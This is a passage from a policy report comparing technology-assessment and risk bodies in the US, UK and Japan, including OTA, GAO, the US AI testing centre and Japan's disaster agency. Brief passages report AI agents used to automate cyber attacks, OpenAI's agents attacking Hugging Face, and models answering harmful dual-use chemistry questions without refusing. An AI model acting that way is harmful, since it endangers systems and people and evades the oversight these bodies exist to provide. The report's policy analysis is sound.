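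The closure saved about $22 million a year, or $15 million compared with Houghton's plan. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA* (1995) puts the Senate's version of the bill at $2.2 billion, $200 million less than the year before. OTA had therefore accounted for less than 1% of Congress's spending on itself. Negotiators set aside $6.1 million for the shutdown, although the Congressional Research Service puts the final amount at $3.6 million.

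### Why Congress closed it

The debate was mainly about whether OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican in charge of the House bill, praised OTA's "invaluable service" but said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work. The Senate's spending committee also wanted to close OTA, but thought its methods were so different from the Research Service's that merging the two would substantially harm the Research Service. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, warned that the other agencies faced cuts too and would struggle to take on specialised work.

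Inouye was right. GAO did not publish its first technology assessment until 2002 and had completed only 16 by April 2020. *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018), from the free-market think tank R Street, cites cuts since 1985 of 29% at the Congressional Research Service and 41% at GAO. Congress had to rebuild OTA's capacity inside GAO, which would have been unnecessary if these agencies had been doing OTA's job.

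The complaint about slowness was more accurate. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that OTA's reports too often came well after Congress had decided. OTA also gave briefings, testimony and shorter papers during its studies, which helped committees that stayed in touch with it. Slowness was a good reason to reform OTA but a poor reason to close it, and opponents in 1995 relied on it much less than on the complaint about duplication.

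Partisan distrust, which the row over missile defence made worse, does not explain the votes on its own. Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, both Republicans, sponsored the Senate effort to save the office, and Houghton's plan could not have passed a Republican House without Republican votes.

The record best supports the explanation that Congress closed OTA as a symbol of budget restraint. Packard wanted the bill to show "the American people that we can downsize", and closing an entire agency did that more visibly than trimming several would have. Vic Fazio, the senior Democrat on his subcommittee, pointed out that the bill was already $26 million below its spending limit, so the House could have kept all of OTA with $4 million to spare.

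OTA was also an easy target because few members had used it. The Federation of American Scientists regards this lack of demand as the real cause of the closure. Only committee chairs could request studies directly, and Democrats had chaired every House committee throughout OTA's existence. In January 1995 Republicans replaced them all, and most of the new chairs had much less experience of requesting work from OTA. The House did not appoint its half of OTA's board that year. Still, the first vote on Houghton's plan failed by only one vote, so a somewhat larger group of satisfied users would probably have given OTA a better chance in the final negotiations.

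### The auditors take over

Congress began asking GAO for technology assessments in 2001, starting with a pilot study of biometric border checks. In 2019 GAO created a dedicated science and technology team. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team grew from 49 staff in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025 and published 32 assessments in that time. The team often starts studies on its own initiative. It also offers advice in as little as 24 hours and two-page briefings within three months, which addresses much of the old complaint about speed.

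The team published two assessments of generative AI in 2024. Its latest assessment, *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), found that attackers had begun to use AI agents to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In one case from June 2026, an attacker used several agents to search security research for new techniques and test malicious code against different security products. GAO listed 16 policy options, including human approval for important actions by AI security tools and simpler backup systems in case the AI fails. Like OTA, GAO called them a menu and did not choose between them.

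GAO took these cases from industry reports, and the experts it consulted said there were no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence. AISI's tests of unreleased models would fill part of that gap. But GAO has the advantage of also auditing federal agencies, so it can check whether they are acting on a danger its scientists have described.

Toby Ord objected to giving this kind of work to the National Audit Office because it lacked expertise. The growth of GAO's team weakens that objection, since GAO also lacked expertise in many technologies and hired it within about six years. A science team inside a large auditor is also harder to single out for a symbolic cut, though it still depends on the auditor's budget. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reported on a bill that would raise GAO's budget by nearly 6%.

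### Attempts to bring OTA back

Members of Congress have tried repeatedly to restore OTA. The House rejected proposals to do so by 252 votes to 115 in 2004, 236 to 191 in 2017 and 217 to 195 in 2018. Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported that the 2018 proposal would have cost $2.5 million and failed largely along party lines. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out.

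The latest bill, from 29 October 2026, has four Democratic sponsors and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. It would rename OTA the Congressional Office of Technology and require it to answer questions within two weeks. The new office would coordinate with GAO and the Research Service to avoid repeating their work. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the bill did not specify any funding, and Congress had only about two months left to pass it.

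The sponsors argue that AI, fusion energy and biotechnology have made independent advice more urgent. Their case is harder to make than the one OTA's defenders made in 1995, because GAO now has more people working on science and technology than OTA had on its permanent staff. The new office could still offer something different if both parties governed it and any member of Congress could use it.

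### The British office that survived

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has a much smaller remit than OTA had and has faced fewer difficulties. Its founders were a group of MPs and peers who had visited similar offices abroad. Margaret Thatcher's government wanted them to demonstrate a need before it would pay, so they raised private money and opened POST in 1989. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made POST permanent in 2001. POST is best known for its neutral briefings, which are traditionally four pages long and often written by doctoral students on fellowships. It has a cross-party board that includes outside scientists, and like OTA it does not recommend policies. It has probably survived partly because it is cheap and its briefings are useful to any MP, but its small staff could not carry out an 18-month study of missile defence or inspect a department's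 plans for an AI emergency.

### Protected from the president, but not from Congress

OTA had much of what British campaigners want for a risk body: an Act, a director with a fixed term, a right to government information and freedom from the executive. These protections worked in 1984, when the Pentagon could not make OTA withdraw Carter's paper. But they could not protect OTA from Congress, the legislature it served. In 1995 Congress closed OTA by ending its funding, without having to repeal the 1972 Act, which is still law.

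An Act of Parliament would not fully protect a UK body's funding either. The Commons votes on public spending every year, and a government with a majority normally wins those votes, so a minister who could not silence a statutory body might still be able to defund it. Fixing the budget for several years would help. So would letting backbenchers and opposition parties request studies, because the body's supporters would then not all lose their posts at one election. The work could also be put inside the National Audit Office, whose budget goes through a commission of MPs instead of the Treasury.

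## US federal offices for catastrophic risk and AI testing

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the US Department of Homeland Security to assess catastrophic risks every ten years, but it created no office to do so. A small centre in the Commerce Department, set up in 2023, tests AI models. It has no founding Act and has been renamed twice.

Neither US office existed when Toby Ord and the Lords committee made their proposals in 2021. Ord and his colleagues wanted to copy TechCongress, an American placement programme for technologists. Later UK proposals were mostly modelled on British institutions, such as the Office for Budget Responsibility and the Climate Change Committee.

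### What the 2022 Act requires

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of its annual defence bill. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies.

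| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on catastrophic and existential risk | Secretary of Homeland Security, with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to each federal interagency plan | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA | None |
| Test the strategy in a national exercise | FEMA | One year after the strategy |
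| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | Secretary of Homeland Security, with FEMA | One year after the exercise |

The risk report must contain experts' estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats, including very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years. Officials must consult 16 groups of senior colleagues, from the president's national security adviser to the head of NASA.

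The U.S. Code requires the strategy's planners to assume that a disaster has knocked out critical infrastructure, that state and local governments can barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. The UK's reasonable worst case deliberately leaves out extremes of this kind.

But the strategy has no deadline, and the dates for the exercise and the second report depend on it. Homeland Security could therefore put off all three indefinitely without missing a deadline. The Act also gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

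An earlier version of the bill would have required the U.S. president to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the committee would have reported on whether the plans to keep government running were adequate for each risk, and written the strategy. The enacted law has no such committee. The committee would not have been a dedicated office either, because its members would have been senior officials with other jobs, but someone would have been responsible for convening it.

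### RAND's assessment

Homeland Security assigned the first assessment to a research centre that RAND, a large non-profit research organisation, runs for it under contract. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the assessment came out around the end of October 2024, ten months after the deadline.

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined six hazards. For each, they estimated the likelihood and consequences where they could, described what drives the risk, judged the quality of the evidence, and listed ways to reduce the danger.

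| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Appears to be rising, but nobody can say by how much |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens | Rising |
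| Climate change | Under 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear signs of past eruptions, but incomplete records | Steady or falling |
| Asteroid causing global devastation | About once in 10 million years | Geological records and astronomical observations | Steady or falling |

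On these figures, a supervolcanic eruption has about a 0.2% chance of happening in the next 30 years, and a globally devastating asteroid strike about 0.0003%. The eruption is nearly 700 times as likely, but both would get the lowest likelihood score on the UK's five-year scale.

The report has a section headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities", and its summary gives no cumulative estimate for the next 30 years, although that is the first thing the Act requires. The reluctance is reasonable because the chance of a nuclear war, unlike an asteroid's path, depends on political decisions and can change within a week. Willis and colleagues similarly thought that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depended on human decisions about safety and use. A single total would have combined a fairly solid estimate for volcanoes with little more than guesses for AI and nuclear war.

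They thought AI could worsen existing risks, including nuclear war and pandemics, or destabilise the economy, government and infrastructure, perhaps to the point where people lost control of their own future. Their countermeasures include human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a system that misbehaves, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist.

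The entry for response and recovery after an AI disaster, however, is "not applicable", because nobody knows how such a disaster would unfold. That seems too pessimistic. If AI makes pandemics and infrastructure failures worse, hospitals, water companies and grid operators can prepare for those familiar emergencies without knowing exactly how AI would cause them.

Two of the report's recommendations also imply different timing for AI planning. The first is that governments should write plans when an assessment has adequate evidence behind it, which would make AI one of the last risks they plan for. The second is that governments should adapt their planning to uncertainties that no research can resolve, which is a reason to start on AI now. An official who wanted to do nothing could easily quote the first recommendation and ignore the second.

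### After the first report

Homeland Security does not appear to have published the required strategy, or any report of an exercise to test it. This is only weak evidence that the work has stopped, because governments keep many emergency plans secret. Legis1 notes that the results of FEMA's national exercises are not public. One of those exercises, on a major cyber incident, could partly overlap with the strategy.

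The next risk report is due in December 2033, when the AI chapter will be nine years old. The UK updates its assessment much more often. The Act doesn't stop Homeland Security from updating its report sooner, but RAND's researchers worked under a single contract order, and no permanent team is responsible for revising their conclusions. A standing body could have reopened the AI chapter in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

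### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* puts the initial budget at $10 million. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It then ran joint tests with its British counterpart. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

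On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. The AI Safety Institute stayed open, and that June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick's promise about AI models that "we're not going to regulate it."

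MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the center's core mission continuing under a new name in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He was largely right about the testing, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

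The centre also gained duties that fit awkwardly with testing. Its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists comparing American systems with those of adversaries, looking for hidden back doors in foreign models, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. If the centre found that an American model could help someone make a nerve agent, its finding would give foreign governments a better argument for rules the centre is supposed to oppose.

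### A difficult year

By April 2026 the centre had six technical teams and had received 17 tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. Its budget was still $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year, the budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing.

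The Commerce Department's AI testing agency changed leaders repeatedly. In April the department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the agency's acting director.

In October the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, so the new name does not mean that the centre works only on machines that outperform people. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported that American diplomats must use the term too.

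The move towards the White House was more important. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff now reported informally to a White House office.

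Critics fear political interference with the findings, while others hope for more attention and money, as with the AI Security Institute's move to the Cabinet Office. But the British institute moved as a whole, in a published reorganisation, and has continued to publish its results.

The American centre has stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It isn't clear that White House influence was the cause. Kratsios and Cairncross had been involved since about April, but the centre later assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, and still lists that assessment on its website. The centre also lost two directors in four months, which could explain why it stopped publishing.

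The centre still publishes guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help an AI model gives a person beyond what they already know. The centre has also issued advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. This guidance helps anyone who runs tests, but a hospital or a member of Congress can't learn from it that a particular product is dangerous.

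A partnership with the company Scale AI has produced a chemistry test, DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best managed about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

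This result is worrying evidence about the models' judgement, though a correct test answer is not a usable weapon. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them. The government chose chemistry as the subject, but Scale built the test and, 20 months after the partnership began, announced the results. A small public body can do more this way, but it then depends on a company that sells testing services to both AI developers and governments.

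### Testing before release

In May 2026 the White House nearly introduced compulsory testing. A draft executive order proposed a mandatory review of frontier models lasting 90 days, according to The Next Web, and would have given the government formal authority to evaluate them. Trump rejected it because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. The order he signed on 2 June, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the process voluntary:

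1. A developer asks the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking abilities exceed a classified threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
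4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as power companies can strengthen their defences early.

The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system. It would give the NSA's testers no power to stop a release, even if they found something alarming two days before it.

CAISSI has a minor role in this process. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyber defence agency design it, and NIST's director is one of several officials they consult. The classified threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing toxic chemicals would fall below it, and the NSA would have no reason to examine it. CAISSI could still test that model under its own agreements if the developer was willing.

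The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA sets the standard and then judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. It proposes government-funded research centres as independent assessors. RAND's catastrophic risk team belongs to one such centre. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't rely on money from the developers they would assess. However, another layer of review would take time, and 30 days is already short for a difficult evaluation.

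Outsiders can't judge how well the process works. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). Five weeks later, it still had not released the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Officials have good reason to hide the test questions, but much less reason to hide which companies take part and what happens when a model does badly.

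The administration has also been willing to compel developers outside this voluntary framework. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers may cooperate with testers partly because they know the government has such powers, or they may become more reluctant to show it their most capable models.

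### Proposals for an office with legal powers

In December 2024, Republican senator Mitt Romney and colleagues from both parties introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to check that developers of the most advanced models had guarded against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber dangers. Developers would have owed the office legal duties, which no federal AI testing body has been able to impose. The bill lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

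The bill had no realistic chance of passing in two weeks, so its failure is weak evidence of how Congress would have voted. Later proposals have tended to rely less on a new federal office. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 bill that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a 2026 draft that would set rules on transparency and security testing.

Outside Congress, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. It argues that safety claims about AI still rest on tests that developers run themselves or buy from firms they choose. A clearinghouse would break the financial link between developer and tester, but would not by itself oblige a developer to give the tester access.

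### What the change of president altered

The 2022 Act survived the change of administration unaltered because a president cannot repeal a statute. Trump's government dismantled the US Agency for International Development, whose head is one of the officials Homeland Security must consult, but the duty to assess catastrophic risks remains. The Act has so far led to one report, which came late, in the last three months of Biden's presidency. Neither administration has published the strategy the Act requires, so the change of government is not the main reason for its absence. The Act set no deadline for the strategy and provided no staff to produce it.

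The testing centre had no such legal protection, so Trump could change its name, duties and reporting line without asking Congress. He kept it in NIST, with the same budget and the same method of voluntary agreements. Its worst problems came more than a year after he took office. Two directors had gone by July, model reports were no longer published, and a testing process put the NSA in charge. A change of government did not cause these problems, so a UK body would also need protection from shifts of attention within a single government. A founding Act could provide only part of that protection. It might have fixed the director's term, but it could not have made the White House consult the centre before choosing the NSA.

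## Japan's offices for resilience, foresight and AI

On 2 November 2026 Japan opened a National Disaster Management Agency, which has 352 posts and is headed by the prime minister. It deals mainly with natural disasters but also helps run the relief system for people evacuated during an armed attack. Other permanent bodies plan long-term resilience, forecast technology, develop AI tests and set AI policy, but none of them is responsible for emerging technology risk in general.

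| Body | Where it sits | Main job | Power over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Resilience Promotion Office | Cabinet Secretariat, which supports the prime minister | Plan how to strengthen the country against natural disasters | The prime minister can make recommendations to ministries |
| National Disaster Management Agency | Directly under the Cabinet | Prepare for natural disasters, respond to them and lead recovery | Ministries must respect its minister's recommendations |
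| National Institute of Science and Technology Policy | Education and science ministry | Survey experts about future technology | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | A public agency under the economy ministry | Develop tests and guidance for AI safety | None |
| AI Strategic Headquarters | Cabinet | Write and promote the national AI plan | Can request information and cooperation |

### Starting from the worst outcome

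Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the *Basic Act for National Resilience Contributing to Preventing and Mitigating Disasters* (Japanese Law Translation, 2013) in December 2013, after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. The Act sets up a headquarters that consists of the whole Cabinet and is led by the prime minister. The National Resilience Promotion Office does the headquarters' daily work.

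The Act requires the headquarters to assess the country's weaknesses while imagining "the worst events that should never happen". It must have the results checked, prioritise measures, and consult local governments and academics before it drafts a national plan. Other government resilience plans must follow this plan. The headquarters can demand documents and explanations from ministries and local governments, but can only ask private companies to cooperate.

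According to the Japan Economic Foundation, officials doing the first assessment listed 45 worst events, identified what each ministry was already doing to avoid them, and chose indicators of progress where they could. The current annual plan, the National Resilience Promotion Headquarters' *国土強靱化年次計画2026* (2026), lists 35, including a breakdown of central government in Tokyo, damage to several airports at once, and a natural disaster during an epidemic.

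One event on the list is the paralysis of medical care because hospitals have lost staff, energy or supply routes. Several ministries work to prevent it. The health ministry strengthens generators, water supplies and emergency communications at major hospitals, the economy ministry supports fuel tanks for buildings that need their own power, and the transport ministry improves the roads that ambulances and supplies would use. Japanese planners start from the consequence and look for everything that could prevent it, whereas a British lead department usually starts from a hazard, such as a flood, and works out the consequences. The Japanese approach makes it harder for a ministry to assume that another ministry is responsible for the problem.

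The method is also limited to natural disasters, which cause all 35 of the plan's worst events. The plan covers a hospital that loses power in an earthquake, for example, but has no worst event for one that loses its records in a cyber attack.

### From assessment to spending

The assessment influences funding in two ways. The government has marked 114 measures as especially necessary for 2026 to 2030, and expects them to cost a little over ¥20 trillion, or roughly £100 billion at ¥200 to the pound. This total includes private projects and public loans as well as ordinary government spending. Ministries also prioritise projects in local resilience plans when awarding grants, which gives local governments a reason to write such plans. By April 2026 every prefecture and more than 99% of municipalities had one.

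It is less clear how much the assessment directs spending. A list of 114 priorities leaves ministers plenty of room to fund what they already wanted. The annual plan contains 405 measures and 883 indicators for tracking them, though the headquarters concedes that the indicators can't capture all progress. It also reports that rising prices were part of the reason some targets in the previous five-year programme could not be met.

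*Japan's National Resilience and the Legacy of 3-11* describes the programme as far more advanced than its counterparts in North America and the EU. Campaigners objected from the start that the law had no outside check on whether projects were necessary or what they would do to the environment, as the Japan Times reported in *Will Japan prepared mean nature ruined* (2014). A 2023 amendment added an expert council to advise on how to evaluate the programme, but the Cabinet still assesses, plans and pays for the work.

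The best available test of the plan is the Nankai Trough, an undersea trench off the Pacific coast where the government expects a very large earthquake. In 2014 ministers aimed to cut the worst-case estimate of about 323,000 deaths by 80% within ten years. In March 2025 the estimate was still 298,000, partly because better maps had enlarged the area at risk of flooding, so the figures understate the improvement. Even so, the country fell far short of its target, despite having a law, a prime minister in the chair and a great deal of money behind the plan. The government adopted the same 80% target again in July 2025.

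### The argument for a disaster agency

Before November 2026, a Cabinet Office division of about 220 people coordinated disaster policy. The Associated Press' *Japan launches a new national agency to deal with disasters* (2026) describes a system of temporary response units assembled from different ministries, with no permanent command centre across them.

The government's main argument for change was that emergencies kept interrupting preparation for the next one. The Cabinet Secretariat's *防災庁の設置について* (2026), a briefing on the new agency, concedes that the division in effect had to suspend planning while it dealt with disasters such as the Noto earthquake of January 2024, which killed 698 people. This happened even though other ministries and local governments sent staff to help. Smaller disasters were taking up the time needed to prepare for a Nankai Trough earthquake, which would be a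 far larger emergency.

Officials also worried about problems that no ministry was clearly responsible for. The Cabinet Secretariat's *防災立国の推進に向けた基本方針* (2025), the policy the Cabinet adopted that December, argues that disasters increasingly involve connected infrastructure with many owners, which no single ministry can protect. A panel of 20 outside experts had met eight times that year to discuss what the agency should do.

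The Diet passed the necessary law in July 2026. The law raised the number of posts from 220 to 352, and gave the agency its own senior civil servant and four departments, for general policy, emergency response, disaster planning and local preparedness. Goshi Hosono, who was the minister in charge of the Fukushima nuclear crisis, runs the agency for the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Regional bureaus are due by July 2028.

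The minister has four powers over the rest of government:

- require documents and explanations from other ministers;
- make recommendations, which those ministers have a legal duty to respect;
- require them to report what they did in response;
- take the matter to the prime minister.

*Japan launches national disaster management agency* (2026), from China's state news service Xinhua, points out that a ministry faces no legal penalty for ignoring a recommendation. That is correct, but a fine on a government department would only move public money around. It matters more that a minister who refuses has to explain why, and that the prime minister, who hears the complaint, can dismiss ministers. The power still depends on the prime minister's interest, a weakness Paddy McGuinness described to the Lords in 2026.

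### What the agency changes

One of the agency's main tools is a local simulation that estimates shortages. If a town expects 10,000 evacuees and has portable toilets for 6,000, it can plan for the other 4,000. Earlier assessments concentrated on estimating deaths and injuries, which a mayor could use to judge how bad the disaster would be but not to decide what to buy. The government has set aside ¥3.5 billion in 2026 for a grant scheme that pays half the cost of such work, along with training and equipment. The resilience programme averages more than ¥4 trillion a year, over a thousand times as much, although that figure also includes private spending.

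Hosono said at the agency's launch that only 15% of municipalities had evacuation plans for older and disabled residents who need help, according to the Associated Press. On its first day, the agency asked households and councils to check their buildings and stock up on water and toilets. *Japan's New Disaster Agency Faces Test as Control Tower* (2026), a report by the Jiji news agency, called such a request very unusual in normal times. The agency is only a month old, so it is too early to say whether it prepares the country better than the old division did.

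The reorganisation may not have solved the problem that justified it, which was that disasters pulled planners away from their work. Planning and response now have separate departments, but the December 2025 policy allows managers to change people's duties when a disaster happens. With 132 more posts, there should be enough staff to keep some planning going during a moderate emergency. In a very large one, the planners could easily end up organising shelters again. Britain merged its resilience planners with its crisis team in 2025, so it now runs some of the risk that Japan was trying to avoid.

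The agency also did not absorb the resilience office. The government's list of 19 laws to transfer to the agency leaves out the 2013 Act, and the Cabinet Secretariat's *内閣官房組織図* (2026), an organisation chart from July, shows the resilience office separately from the team preparing the new agency. Traditionally, resilience plans mostly cover measures before any disaster, while disaster plans mostly cover the response to a particular one, as Iwate Prefecture's *岩手県国土強靱化地域計画の概要* explains. But the new agency has a strong mandate for prevention too, so both offices now look for weaknesses and decide which to fix first. Under the policy they must cooperate, but the need for two offices is open to question.

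### Asking thousands of experts twice

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, a government research institute founded in 1988, has run the surveys since the early 1990s. They use the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s.

Panels of specialists write a list of possible developments, such as a treatment for a disease or a new kind of battery. The institute then asks a much larger group how important each one is, when it will become technically possible, and when society will begin to use it. In the next round, the same people see how everyone answered and can revise their own answers. Answers are anonymous, so a junior researcher does not have to contradict a famous professor in public. The survey published in 2019 covered 702 topics, and more than 5,000 experts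 completed both rounds.

When researchers returned to the topics in the 1971 survey about two decades later, roughly two-thirds had come true at least in part, but fewer than a third had come true in full. Much of the apparent success therefore depends on how generously one counts partial success. A forecast can also come true without getting the date right. Britain ran its own large Delphi survey in the mid-1990s, with Japan's as an example, and Brandes (2009) later found that its experts had been too optimistic about timing.

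The feedback round corrects careless answers, but it also encourages experts to move towards the middle. That is a drawback for anyone worried about extreme risks, because the lone expert who expects a dangerous technology in five years may be the one worth hearing. The topics are a bigger limitation, because most describe things that scientists hope to achieve. The survey is therefore better at finding promising research than at finding dangers, and it produces no forecast for anything nobody thought to include.

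A survey every five years is also too slow for AI, because it would miss several generations of models. A UK body could use the same method every few months with a smaller group, keeping the outlying answers and the reasons for them. The institute cannot make a ministry act on its results, and the 2013 Act does not require the resilience office to use them.

### An AI law without fines

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. A committee from several ministries guides its work. It has published methods for evaluating and red-teaming AI systems, and has worked on joint tests with its foreign counterparts. Like the British institute, it cannot demand a model from a company or stop a release. It is much smaller, with about 30 people at the end of 2025. Takaichi wanted at that time to double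 the number quickly and eventually reach about 200, close to British levels.

The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, covers policy rather than testing. It created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every minister belongs to. The headquarters drafts a basic plan for AI, and the Cabinet adopted the first one that December. Britain's AI Cabinet Committee has a similar chair and purpose, but no Act established it.

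Under the Act, the government must issue guidelines on the proper use of AI, study cases in which misuse has harmed people's rights, and give companies advice or guidance. Companies have a duty to cooperate. The Act does not provide for fines, licences or a power to withdraw a model.

The government used this approach in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people. The Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, and the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, said that legal measures were possible if it did not. X restricted the feature that month. But regulators elsewhere were also pressing the company, including Britain's Ofcom, which had opened a formal investigation that could lead to large fines. The case therefore shows that the Japanese government can act quickly without penalties, but not that its request would have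 been enough on its own.

The Japanese Communist Party voted against the bill, arguing that it promoted AI without protecting people's rights or regulating dangerous uses. Other members of the Diet supported it but wanted stronger action on sexual deepfakes. The government replied that criminal, copyright and privacy laws already applied to AI, and that stricter rules could discourage its development in Japan, where fewer people used it than in the United States or China. Yet one of the surveys the government cited in support of the bill found that only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe.

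The reply is reasonable for fraud or fake images, which involve a victim, an offender and an offence, but much less convincing for a model that could help someone build a weapon. Existing law can punish the person who uses the model, but the useful time to act is before its release, and neither the Act nor the institute gives officials any power then.

### What Britain could borrow

None of the main UK proposals seems to be modelled on a Japanese body. This is a pity in one respect, because Japan's list of worst events would be easy to copy. British officials could ask what would keep hospitals running for two weeks without their computers, then make each department show how it would help. They would not need to know whether the cause was an AI agent, a criminal gang or a faulty update. A British list would have to include causes other than natural disasters, which the Japanese list does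 not.

The minister's four powers would also suit Whitehall quite well. They are stronger than the right to publish a report, the main sanction of the Office the Lords proposed, but they leave each department in charge of its own work, as the lead department rule requires. A prime minister could introduce something similar by instruction, though the duty to respond would last only if it were set out in an Act.

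Other parts depend on Japan's circumstances. The Japanese think tank IPP counts seven earthquakes of the highest intensity in 30 years. It also cites the insurer Munich Re's index of natural hazards, in which Tokyo and Yokohama score 710 and London scores below 100. The government's earthquake experts put the chance of a major Nankai Trough earthquake in the next 30 years at 60% to 90% or more. A Japanese minister who neglects preparation has a fair chance of being exposed by a disaster, and voters have usually seen one recently enough to support the spending. A British agency for rare technological disasters might go decades without a chance to prove its worth, which would make it an easier target for cuts.

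Non-binding rules may not work as well outside Japan either. Japanese ministries have long guided companies informally, and companies have reason to comply because they may later need the same officials' approval for something else. This pressure works best on domestic firms with a lasting relationship to a ministry, but the companies that build the most capable AI models are mostly American. Japan is in much the same position as Britain in this respect, so its law is poor evidence that a developer would keep cooperating voluntarily if it had a strong reason to refuse.

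Japan also doesn't offer a test of the independent auditor that Baroness Hallett and others wanted. The prime minister heads the disaster agency, the resilience headquarters and the AI headquarters, so these bodies can push ministries but are poorly placed to criticise the government. AI is also as weakly connected to general preparedness as it is in London. If AI agents shut down hospital records across three prefectures, the disaster agency would probably not lead the response, because its work centres on natural disasters. The Cabinet Secretariat has a crisis manager and a cybersecurity office that could. The hospitals, however, would be relying on earthquake preparations, which would provide generators and water but might not include copies of patients' records.

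## The arguments for and against, tested across the cases

Hardly any of the bodies governments have created can compel a technology company to do anything. They differ much more in their legal basis and how much they can find out.

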